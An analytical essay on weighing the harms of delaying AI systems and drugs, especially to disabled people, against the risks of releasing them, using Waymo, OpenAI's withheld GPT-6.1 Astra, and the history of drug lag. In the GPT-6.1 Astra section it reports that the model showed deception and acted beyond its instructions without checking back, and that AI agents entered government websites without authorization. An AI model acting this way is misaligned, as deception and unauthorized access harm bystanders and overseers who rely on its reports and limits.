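# How the costs of delaying AI to disabled people and others who gain most should weigh against the risks of release

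## What is being weighed when an AI system is held back

When a developer or regulator keeps an AI system from the public because it may be dangerous, the people who would have used it go without. Most of them lose little, but some lose a great deal, such as a blind person who cannot drive or a patient who will die before the next trial ends. Drug regulators and their critics have argued for decades about how to count such losses. They often use the term "drug lag", which refers to the time between a drug's availability in one country and its approval in another, and to the harm that critics attribute to that delay. The same debate now extends to driverless cars, mental health chatbots and the most capable general-purpose AI models.

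Justin Salisbury is blind and lives in Minneapolis, where the driverless taxi company Waymo has been testing its cars. In September 2026 he told the City Council that drivers sometimes cancel his rides without warning, and that he wonders whether his disability is the reason. According to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026), other blind residents had told him of the same trouble, especially those with service animals. He said that poor transport is part of why disabled people do not get the jobs they need, and that he might choose a driverless car if he could.

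On the other side are people such as road workers in California. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged that such incursions put workers at risk, though Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. In discussions of risk, these workers are bystanders, meaning people exposed to a system's dangers who neither chose it nor benefit from it directly.

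Salisbury's loss is modest on any given day, but it is close to certain and recurs every time he needs to go somewhere. The worker's loss is improbable on any given night but could be her life. Most of the difficulty in comparing delay with release comes from having to weigh modest, recurring, near-certain losses against improbable but severe ones.

### Forms of caution

How much Salisbury loses depends on what the authorities or the company hold back. A ban takes everything away indefinitely. Minnesota may already have a ban in effect, though it never passed one. The state's driving laws mostly assume that a car has a driver, and State Senator Scott Dibble takes the lack of specific rules to mean that driverless cars cannot operate there. Some Minneapolis council members think it means they can.

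When a company postpones a release, users go without the model for longer. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delayed its model GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, then released it in September. Users lost only the months of access between the planned release and the actual one.

Removing one feature of a product leaves the rest in place, but it can be a nuisance to one person and close to a ban for another. On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It kept carrying passengers on surface streets, where it says it provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The order means a slower trip for many riders, but it may mean no usable trip at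 all for someone who cannot drive and whose job is thirty miles away.

Developers can also release a system to a few users first. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to enterprise customers with what the company calls Daybreak access, and to paying ChatGPT users in the following days. A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect, but it helps those with the most to gain only if someone picks the first users with them in mind.

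Some measures fall between these. The ordinance before the Minneapolis council would have let driverless taxis run with a licensed driver in the front seat as a "human monitor". Each fare would still have had to cover a driver's wage, and each ride would still have depended on a driver, and Salisbury says drivers have been cancelling on him. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and a vote to override the veto failed 7-5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

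### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was held back because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Press accounts disagreed on whether the September decision was a cancellation or a delay. For users, the result was a delay of between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

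Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the expected gain from the model as a major improvement, above all in handling tasks without human help. While it was held back, users still had GPT-6 Astra, which was a few weeks old, and two other new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The loss from a delay is the benefit of the missing system minus the benefit of the substitute, meaning whatever people use while they wait.

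GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did arrive, gives a rough idea of the difference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good, a typical subscriber went some weeks with a somewhat weaker and more expensive assistant. A paralysed user who depends on an AI agent to use websites would have lost more in those weeks, because they would have had to wait for a helper whenever the weaker model couldn't finish a task alone.

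The people the decision protected are harder to identify. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI had recently disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorization. The owners of such sites are bystanders, like the road crew. The story also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence would have made the model useful to somebody who cannot step in and help it, but it also makes an agent dangerous when it meets a barrier it should respect.

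The decision looks easy to defend, given small losses, good substitutes and a short gap. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) defends it but objects to a private company deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Strictly, though, judging the decision requires knowing both the chance that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done serious harm and the chance that the model that replaced it would. A poor result on an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, is evidence about the first chance but doesn't settle it.

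### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides on a release does so before knowing how the system will turn out. That gives four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes.

| | The system would do more good than harm | The system would do more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Release it** | Correct release | False approval |
| **Withhold or delay it** | False rejection | Correct refusal |

A false approval means releasing something that does more harm than good, and a false rejection means withholding or delaying something that would have done more good than harm. Many authors call the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error, but some swap the labels because they start from a different assumption. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true, and a Type II error means keeping one that is false. If a regulator starts by assuming that a drug does not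 work, approving a useless drug is a Type I error. If an author starts by assuming that a product is safe, approving an unsafe product is a Type II error.

The table's columns describe how the system would actually perform, which nobody knows when the decision is made. A regulator can therefore weigh the evidence well and still end up with a bad outcome. The table also oversimplifies most real decisions. It puts a six-week delay and a permanent ban in the same row, and distinguishing between them requires numbers.

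### The basic comparison

Suppose a developer can release a system now or wait T months, using the time to test and repair it. Write p0 for the probability that the system causes a serious harm if released now, pT for the same probability after the wait, and H for the size of that harm. Releasing now carries an expected harm of p0 × H, and releasing later an expected harm of pT × H, so waiting saves the difference. It also has a price. If N people would benefit, and each would gain b a month, they forgo T × N × b between them. Waiting is worth it only if

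(p0 − pT) × H > T × N × b

Weighing the costs of delay against the risks of release requires a common unit. Health economists commonly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for its health-related quality. A year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at a score of 0.5. "Healthy years" below means QALYs.

Suppose a service has N = 10,000 beneficiaries, each of whom gains b = 0.01 healthy years a month. A person gains that much when their quality score rises by 0.12 for one month (0.12 / 12 = 0.01). The possible harm is H = 20,000 healthy years, roughly 500 deaths of people who each had forty healthy years left. Six more months of work would reduce the risk of that harm from 5% to 1%.

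- Waiting saves (0.05 − 0.01) × 20,000 = 800 healthy years.
- Waiting forgoes 6 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 600 healthy years.

So the developer should wait. The margin is thin, however, and fairly small changes to the inputs overturn the result.

One such change concerns who the beneficiaries are. If they are already badly off, a decision-maker might count each of their gains at 1.5 times its size, as some theories of justice would allow. The 600 then becomes 900, which is more than 800, so the developer should release now. Any weight above one and a third gives the same result. The decision changes because these people's gains count for more, while the risk, the harm and the technology stay the same.

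The substitute can have an equally large effect. In the formula, b must be the gain over what people already have, which for Salisbury means rides with drivers who sometimes cancel. Suppose the new service is worth 0.02 healthy years a month compared with no transport, and the existing rides already supply half of that. An analyst who forgets them will put the loss from waiting at 1,200 instead of 600 and recommend release. The opposite mistake is to treat a substitute as adequate because it exists, even though a ride that may not turn up is of little use to someone who has to be at work by eight.

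The formula also includes the fall in risk during a delay, which depends on the safety improvements somebody actually makes, since time alone does not make a system safer. If six months of work had brought the risk down only to 3%, waiting would save 400 healthy years and forgo 600. Waymo's freeway service shows how uncertain the fall in risk can be. The company paused freeway trips in May 2026 after similar incidents, made corrections and brought the trips back gradually from late July, as Sataua recounts. By November its cars were again driving into construction zones. Riders had borne the full loss of service from the first pause, but it had improved safety less than the company or the DMV had hoped.

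A delay can also pass the test and still be too long. In the example, each month of waiting loses 100 healthy years, so a month is worth waiting only if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point. Suppose most of the repair comes early, and the risk falls from 5% to 2% in the first two months and to 1% over the next four. The first two months save 600 healthy years and lose 200, while the remaining four save 200 and lose 400. Compared with no delay, waiting six months gains 200 healthy years and waiting two months gains 400, so a developer who considers only whether to wait, and not how long, could miss the better option.

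The formula is based on the assumptions that the system will be worth releasing after the wait and that its benefits from then on will be the same whether or not the developer waits. Using it also requires estimates of p0 and pT. It may be fair to assume that someone can estimate these for a system that has driven millions of miles on the road, but for a new kind of AI model the figures may be little better than guesses.

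The formula's largest omission is who gains or loses the healthy years it adds up. The 800 years of harm fall on people in the road worker's position, and the 600 years of benefit go to people in Salisbury's. Some moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, which favours release in cases like Salisbury's. Others give more weight to harm that a decision-maker causes than to benefits it fails to provide, which favours waiting. Weighting the benefits by 1.5 gives 900 against 800, which favours release, but also weighting the harm by 1.2 raises it to 960, so the developer should wait. The following sections examine each term of the comparison, beginning with the size of the loss, and the considerations the formula leaves out.

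## How the human cost of slow drug approval was estimated

The example above took the monthly loss from waiting as given. Estimating it in practice means working out how people would have fared if they had got the product sooner. Economists and doctors have made such estimates for medicines since the early 1970s. They had a clear change to study from 1962, when the US Congress made it much harder to bring a new drug to market.

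Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it unless the agency rejected the application within sixty days. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes how the 1962 amendments also required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to file a detailed plan with the FDA before testing it on people. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

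Congress was reacting to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used the old law to keep it off the American market because she thought the testing inadequate. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented such a tragedy. But the amendments did tighten the rules on experimental use. Under the old rules, about 20,000 American patients had received thalidomide as an experimental drug, and ten babies had birth defects as a result.

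### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman pioneered the cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 law in a 1973 paper. He first predicted how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, assuming that the number would keep responding to growth in demand for medicines as it had before 1962. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that he predicted about 41 new chemical entities, or drugs with a new molecular structure, a year. Companies actually introduced about 16.

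The value of those 25 missing drugs a year depends on whether they would have worked, since Congress had meant to keep useless drugs out. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, demand for a typical new drug would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He compared demand shortly after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent.

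He then valued each effect in money using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. As Seidman reports the results, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

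Peltzman's critics doubted that the amendments had caused the whole fall in new drugs. Gieringer (1985), himself a critic of the FDA, points out in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had one too. Peltzman's partial answer was that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to the number in Britain, which a worldwide slump alone would not explain.

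A harder problem is that sales are a poor guide to health. Gieringer notes that sellers of worthless patent medicines often made a lot of money. The FDA also objected to counting all new drugs equally, saying the flow of important ones had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's idea of importance was highly subjective.

Peltzman's main figures also leave out deaths and injuries. He tried to compare the harm from an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances, but he thought the safest conclusion was that the law had not yet had a large effect on either. When he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1973, its chairman, Gaylord Nelson, challenged him to name one significant drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his analysis depended as much on drugs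 nobody had developed as on drugs available only abroad.

### Wardell's comparison with Britain

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the specific drugs that doctors could prescribe in Britain and in the United States. He assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs much more similarly before 1962 than after. Time's *The Drug Lag* reports that of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962, only 21 first became available in the United States alone. In a later update covering nine areas of medicine up to March 1979, Wardell's team found that three to four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States.

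A longer list of drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors thought the drugs were important, but most American doctors had not heard of them. The FDA took this more seriously than it had taken Peltzman's work. In 1973 it had told the Senate that Americans were missing nothing significant, but a year later the director of its Bureau of Drugs conceded that some of the foreign drugs offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience.

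Critics of the FDA estimated the deaths caused by slow approval by multiplying the lives a drug saves each year by the years of delay. Gieringer explains that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay results in 1,000 deaths. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, a 1979 article, Wardell applied this reasoning to beta-blockers, which blunt the effect of adrenaline on the heart. He estimated that the beta-blocker practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally" in heart attack patients. Three years earlier, Sweden had approved a similar drug, alprenolol, for preventing deaths after heart attacks. At 10,000 deaths a year, a three-year delay comes to 30,000 deaths.

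### What became of practolol

Practolol is a strange example to use for this argument because its maker had already withdrawn it. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) launched it in Britain in June 1970 under the name Eraldin. According to Hansard (1976), the official record of the British Parliament, the drug improved on the earlier beta-blocker because patients with asthma or bronchitis could take it. In June 1974 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked it to inflamed eyes and rashes. That December doctors reported in the *Lancet* that it could also damage the lining of the abdomen, in some cases badly enough to block the gut. ICI restricted the drug to hospitals in July 1975 and withdrew all oral forms in September 1976.

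*Untoward effects associated with practolol administration* (Wright, 1975) describes 27 people with eye damage, three of whom suffered profound loss of vision. Hansard records that by July 1976 the authorities knew of 14 deaths among patients who had taken the drug, though two of those patients had also been taking other medicines. By mid-1980, about 1,300 people had accepted payments from a compensation scheme set up by ICI, according to Hansard (1981), which also counts over 1,000 claims that ICI rejected because the medical evidence did not show permanent injury from the drug.

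Yet practolol probably did save lives. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes a controlled trial in 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. The researchers had planned to include 4,000 but stopped early because of the side effects. Significantly fewer patients died on practolol than in the comparison group, but almost all of the benefit was in people whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart. The researchers thought the benefit came from blocking adrenaline, which other beta-blockers also do, and recommended using one of those instead.

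Wardell knew all this in 1979 and argued that the benefit far exceeded the harm. He may well have been right if the alternative was no treatment. The American population was about four times Britain's, so the British record suggests that practolol would have caused roughly 60 deaths and 5,000 compensated injuries in the United States over six years. Even if Wardell's figure was ten times too high, the drug would have prevented 6,000 deaths in that time. But compared with a safer beta-blocker that works equally well, practolol offers most patients no extra benefit to offset its injuries.

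Americans escaped the injuries because people in Britain had taken the drug first. The FDA's tests would not have caught the side effects, which had not appeared in animal studies and did not appear in a further long-term animal study that was under way when the reports came in. According to Gieringer, they emerged only after about 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain. Americans were also safer from thalidomide because people elsewhere had taken it first, and 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects. This kind of delay reduces risk for one country only while people in other countries are taking the drug, and if every country had waited, they would all have learned much less.

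### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The phrase "lives saved per year" combines several quantities. Written out in full, the calculation is

deaths from delay = D × N × u × (r − s)

Here D is the number of years of delay that the regulator caused, N is the number of people each year whom the drug could help, and u is the share of them who would take it. The drug lowers a patient's risk of death by r, and whatever the patient uses in the meantime already lowers it by s. Estimates of each of these quantities can be wrong. If 400,000 people a year could benefit, all of them took the drug, it cut their risk by 2.5 percentage points and they had no substitute, it would save 10,000 lives a year. The inputs in this example are invented to match the size of Wardell's estimate.

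By writing "optimally", Wardell assumed a u close to 1, but doctors prescribed beta-blockers far less often than that. *Beta blockers* reports on a study of heart attack patients with conditions that made doctors wary of the drugs, such as old age, lung disease or diabetes. Only 34% of them left hospital with a prescription, even though no regulator was keeping the drugs from them. The patients who got a prescription had a 40% lower death rate. At that level of uptake, the estimate of 10,000 lives falls to 3,400. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports that wider prescribing could have prevented more than 19,000 deaths in a group of just over 200,000 patients.

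Kathryn Phillips and colleagues later modelled the effect of giving beta-blockers to every eligible American who survived a first heart attack. They estimated that this would prevent 72,000 deaths from heart disease over twenty years, or about 3,600 a year, according to The Scientist's *Benefits from beta-blockers after heart attacks*. The model measured the gain from extending the use of drugs that many patients already took, so it doesn't directly test Wardell's estimate. The result still suggests that thousands of lives a year were at stake, as he believed, and that many of them depended on whether doctors prescribed the drugs after approval.

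Practolol is weakest as an example on the term s. American doctors had had another beta-blocker, propranolol, since 1968 and could legally give it to heart attack patients. If the benefit came from blocking adrenaline, propranolol could have provided most of it. Some patients with asthma or heart failure couldn't take propranolol, and they had a real claim to practolol. Wardell makes the more general point that two drugs can look alike on average but help different people, so that each works for half the population and together they work for everyone.

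But doctors may often not have used propranolol as a substitute. The FDA had not approved it for preventing second heart attacks, and Gieringer notes that doctors were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes. Much of the loss may therefore have come from slow approval of a new use for an old drug, rather than from practolol's absence.

The estimate also depends on the length of the delay, D. The FDA spent no time reviewing practolol, because ICI never submitted it. Strict rules may have deterred the company, but so may other things, and an estimate that blames the regulator has to show which did. Nor can an estimate fairly count 10,000 lives a year from 1970, when practolol went on sale in Britain. The large trial showing that it prevented deaths after heart attacks did not appear until September 1975, two months after ICI had restricted the drug.

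In Gieringer's example of timolol, the estimated number of deaths depends heavily on when the delay is assumed to begin. The FDA approved this beta-blocker for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after a study showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Seven months at that rate comes to roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Gieringer then counts from 1974 instead, when there was already some clinical evidence for beta-blockers as a class, and gets 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

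The larger figure relies on hindsight. It comes from picking a drug that succeeded and counting back to the earliest favourable study, which will always make caution look bad. In 1974 a regulator had suggestive evidence about beta-blockers and about many other drugs, some of which would turn out to be useless or harmful. A rule loose enough to approve timolol then would have let some of those through as well. A fair test would add up the results for every drug with evidence of that strength at the time, including the failures.

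Even r changes over time, so an estimate from 1975 would not carry over to patients today. As other treatment for heart attacks improved, many doctors stopped giving beta-blockers to certain patients. *Phased-out heart drug turns out to save lives* (Hildebrandt, 2025) reports new international studies suggesting that some of those patients do still benefit.

Gieringer also tried to make an estimate that didn't depend on any single drug. With help from medical experts, he estimated how much new drugs had contributed to the fall in American death rates from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia between 1950 and 1977. He calculated that delaying all of those benefits by a year would cause 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. Based on drug disasters in other countries, he estimated that the FDA's extra strictness prevented about 5,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade,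 or 10,000 at most.

Gieringer's estimate is better than reasoning from practolol, since it covers drugs of many kinds and includes a figure for the harm that caution prevents. It is still rough, because he calls the shares he credits to drugs "best guess" estimates. He also concedes that doctors underused blood pressure drugs for over a decade until a public education campaign, so earlier approval might have saved few people in those years. His count leaves out nonfatal illness, which would raise the estimated harm from delay. It also counts every death equally, though a vaccine that saves a child adds far more healthy years than a drug that gives an 80-year-old two more years.

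### Visible and invisible victims

Regulators might overlook how much harm delay does, and the usual explanation is that they are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. When a drug harms patients, reporters can film them and their families can testify. Someone who dies for want of a drug that the FDA has not approved usually never knew it existed, and the family has no decision to blame.

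Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, described the pressure from the inside. According to the record of Senate hearings in 1974 that Seidman cites, Schmidt said that hearings criticizing the approval of a new drug had been too frequent to count. In the agency's whole history, he said, "we are unable to find one instance" of a hearing into its failure to approve one. (Econlib dates a similar remark by Schmidt to 1972.)

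Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, Miller says his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

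The same source argues that false rejections are worse than false approvals because a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and reviews that can correct the mistake, while a missing drug leads to none of these. The case of practolol supports this only in part. Doctors did find the problem, but the first warning took four years to appear in print, and ICI took another two to withdraw the tablets.

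When congressmen could see who was harmed by delay, they sometimes pressed the FDA for speed rather than caution. In 1970 the FDA approved L-dopa for Parkinson's disease before the usual final stage of trials, and Wardell writes that congressmen who had the disease had urged it to. AIDS activists later pressed for faster approval on a much larger scale.

Drug companies also push for approval. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, told the Senate in 1974 that they applied a thousand times more pressure than consumer groups did. An official investigation in 1977 found that senior FDA officials had used improper methods to sideline reviewers who were adversarial towards companies. It also found that industry had not ordered this, and that the officials believed the agency should approve drugs more readily. So the incentives that Schmidt described were real, but they didn't alone determine how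 the FDA behaved, and they don't show how many people died as a result. Some of the reluctance to be blamed for an approval may also reflect omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful failures to act.

### What happened when review became faster

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which gave the FDA more money in return for faster reviews. Companies pay fees with their applications, and the agency has to meet targets for how quickly it processes them. Researchers could then study what actually happened when reviews sped up.

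In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied the change. According to Mulligan, they found that it significantly benefited consumers and drug developers, with minimal loss of safety. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* similarly claims that the FDA withdrew more drugs in the 1990s only because it had approved more, and that the rate of withdrawal did not rise.

That is reassuring, though a withdrawal rate is a crude measure of harm. A drug that ten thousand people took counts the same as one that ten million took, and drugs that stay on sale with stronger warnings don't count at all. Withdrawals also take time, so practolol would have counted as a success for its first four years.

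Also in 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. This is compatible with Philipson's result, because an agency can speed up review either by hiring more reviewers or by rushing to meet a deadline, and only rushing gives much reason to expect worse decisions. Faster review may therefore be worth having overall, even if the deadlines do some damage.

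In 1982 the FDA gave fast-track approval to Oraflex, an arthritis drug, relying partly on foreign data. The drug was toxic, and Gieringer puts the deaths at 11 in the United States and about 60 in Britain before it left the market. Some patients said that nothing else had helped them as much.

Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, has updated Peltzman's work with two newer cases. The first is generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. The FDA has already judged the originals effective, so slow approval of copies does little to protect anyone from useless treatment. Average monthly approvals of generics rose from 54 to 73 after the agency changed its policy in 2017. Mulligan estimates that easier entry for generics between 2012 and 2020 produced a net gain worth about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. That is well below the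 roughly 8% of industry revenue that Peltzman thought the 1962 law had cost.

His second case is the COVID-19 vaccines, where the estimated cost of delay is far larger. Mulligan supposes a six-month delay during which 250,000 Americans would die of the disease, and a vaccine that prevents 90% of those deaths. He values each death at $2.1 million, which is low by the standards of the field, because those who died had on average only about four healthy years left. This puts the cost of the delay at $0.47 trillion. With another method, which adds what people give up by staying away from work, school and each other while they wait, he gets between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion.

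The threefold range comes from different assumptions about how much a vaccine would revive the economy and reduce deaths. Mulligan can reasonably argue that slow uptake doesn't matter much here, because a delay in approval pushes back every later stage by about the same amount. But this is another example chosen from products that worked, and a general assessment of faster approval would also have to count the vaccine candidates that failed.

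Mulligan's most useful addition is that the substitutes people turn to may be worse than nothing. Most of the argument over practolol was about whether Americans had a substitute that was nearly as good. During the pandemic, a fifth of American adults skipped or delayed medical appointments for serious problems to avoid infection, and many school districts made reopening depend on vaccinating teachers. In 2010, a harder-to-abuse form of the painkiller OxyContin replaced the original, a policy the FDA had pursued, and several studies concluded that many users moved to heroin and illegal fentanyl as a result. In such cases s is negative, and a calculation that sets it to zero understates the harm of delay.

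### Estimating the cost of delaying an AI product

An estimate for an AI product needs the same terms, but two of them differ. Drug side effects fall mostly on patients, who can decide that a risk is worth taking. A driverless car can also endanger bystanders such as road workers, so the estimate has to include their expected losses separately from the passengers'. AI products also change faster than drugs. Practolol was the same chemical in 1970 and 1975, whereas a developer can replace a model within weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The benefit of an early release therefore lasts only until the next version, and the estimate has to include a forecast of how both the product and its rivals will improve. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have tried to make such a forecast for driverless cars.

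Suppose a company has built an AI agent that fills in online forms for people who cannot use a keyboard, and its release is delayed by six months, partly by a regulator's review. The company says 100,000 people could each gain 0.01 healthy years a month from the agent, so the delay loses them 6,000 healthy years in total. If only 30% of them would have used the agent in those months, the figure falls to 1,800. If their current software or a helper already provides half the benefit, it falls to 900. If the company also spent two of the six months repairing its own payment system, the regulator caused only four months of the delay, and the figure falls to 600. Finally, if one in three agents that look this good in early testing turns out not to work, the expected loss is 400 healthy years.

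The corrections can also raise the estimate. Suppose that during the delay a quarter of those 30,000 users rely on an unreliable agent that submits wrong benefit claims in their names, which leaves each of them 0.005 healthy years a month worse off than having no help. Each would then gain 0.015 healthy years a month from the new agent, three times as much as the other users, and the expected loss from the regulator's delay would rise from 400 to 600.

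## How much evidence to require, and early access for people who cannot wait

The form-filling agent in the last example had a two-in-three chance of working. Those odds could be ample for releasing one product and far too low for another, depending on how much users gain if it works and lose if it doesn't. Drug regulators have mostly applied one statistical standard to every disease, and patients with fatal illnesses have argued for decades that it is too strict for them.

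### The break-even probability

Write p for the probability that a product works, B for what its users gain if it does, and C for what they lose if it doesn't. Releasing it brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, while withholding it brings neither. Release is therefore better when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

For a fatal disease with no treatment, a working drug might give a patient 10 units of health, while a useless one would take away 1 unit through side effects. The threshold is 1 / (10 + 1), or about 9%, so a drug with a 30% chance of working passes. For a mild disease, a working drug might give 1 unit, while the side effects of a useless one could take away 10. The threshold is then 10 / (1 + 10), or about 91%, so a drug with an 80% chance of working fails.

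If the form-filling agent has a two in three chance of working, it is worth releasing as long as a failure would harm its users less than twice as much as success would help them. That is probably true if a failure only wastes an afternoon, but not if it gets someone's disability benefits stopped.

This rule compares releasing a product now with never releasing it, but running another trial first is usually also an option. Suppose a trial would settle whether the drug works, and waiting for it loses a share f of the benefit. Waiting avoids an expected loss of (1 − p) × C but gives up an expected benefit of f × p × B. For the fatal disease and a drug with a 30% chance of working, waiting avoids 0.7 units and gives up 3 × f, so the trial is worth waiting for only if f is below about 23%.

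The value of f varies by patient. Someone whose disease is progressing slowly might lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting, and should wait. A patient who will die before the trial ends loses all of it, and should take the drug now. A single release date is bound to be wrong for one of them, even though they have the same disease and the same evidence. This is the basic case for giving some people early access while the trial continues for everyone else, though it assumes that enough people will still join the trial.

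### Matching the standard to the disease

The usual standard in drug trials is a false-approval rate of 2.5%, which means that a drug that does nothing will look good enough to approve, by luck, in one trial out of forty. The share of approved drugs that are useless is a different number, because it also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials that detect a working drug 90% of the time. Then 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones pass, so 97% of approved drugs work. If only 100 of the 1,000 work, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so 80% of approved drugs work.

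*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the best false-approval rate for a drug given the burden of the disease it treats. For pancreatic cancer, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so by this calculation the conventional standard is too lax for that disease.

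An earlier version of the work, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), explains the method and gives results for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. To measure a disease's severity, the economists added its yearly deaths to the years people lived with disability because of it, weighting each year by how disabling the condition was. They then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and diabetes 0.05. Injuries from medical treatment scored 0.07 on the same formula, and the economists used that figure for the harm from a useless drug, whichever disease it was meant to treat.

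Next they looked for the trial size and pass mark that would minimise total expected harm, including harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone who has to wait for a good drug until the trial ends. They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working.

In this model, B is the severity and C is 0.07. The last column of the table shows the result of the break-even formula with these values.

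| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Approve if the chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 28% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 41% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.06 | 1.5% | 54% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 58% |
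| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The result for pancreatic cancer is almost the same as for the invented fatal disease above. The best trial is also much smaller than for prostate cancer, with 1,027 patients in each group instead of 2,414, because each extra month of recruiting harms patients so much.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cites Montazerhodjat and Lo's work in arguing that the FDA is "far too conservative" and that sick people are dying as a result. That reading is selective, because the conventional rate was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases but too lax for diabetes, chronic obstructive lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Those five make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the data. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise regulators as too cautious or too bold without specifying the burden of disease.

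The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too high. The model sets the loss from rejecting a working drug equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would cure it. Most cancer drugs do much less. If a drug would remove a tenth of the burden, B falls from 0.71 to 0.071 and the break-even probability rises from 9% to about 50%. The best false-approval rate would then be about 4.5%, the model's figure for a type of pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients. That is still above 2.5%, but it leaves little case for a radically different standard.

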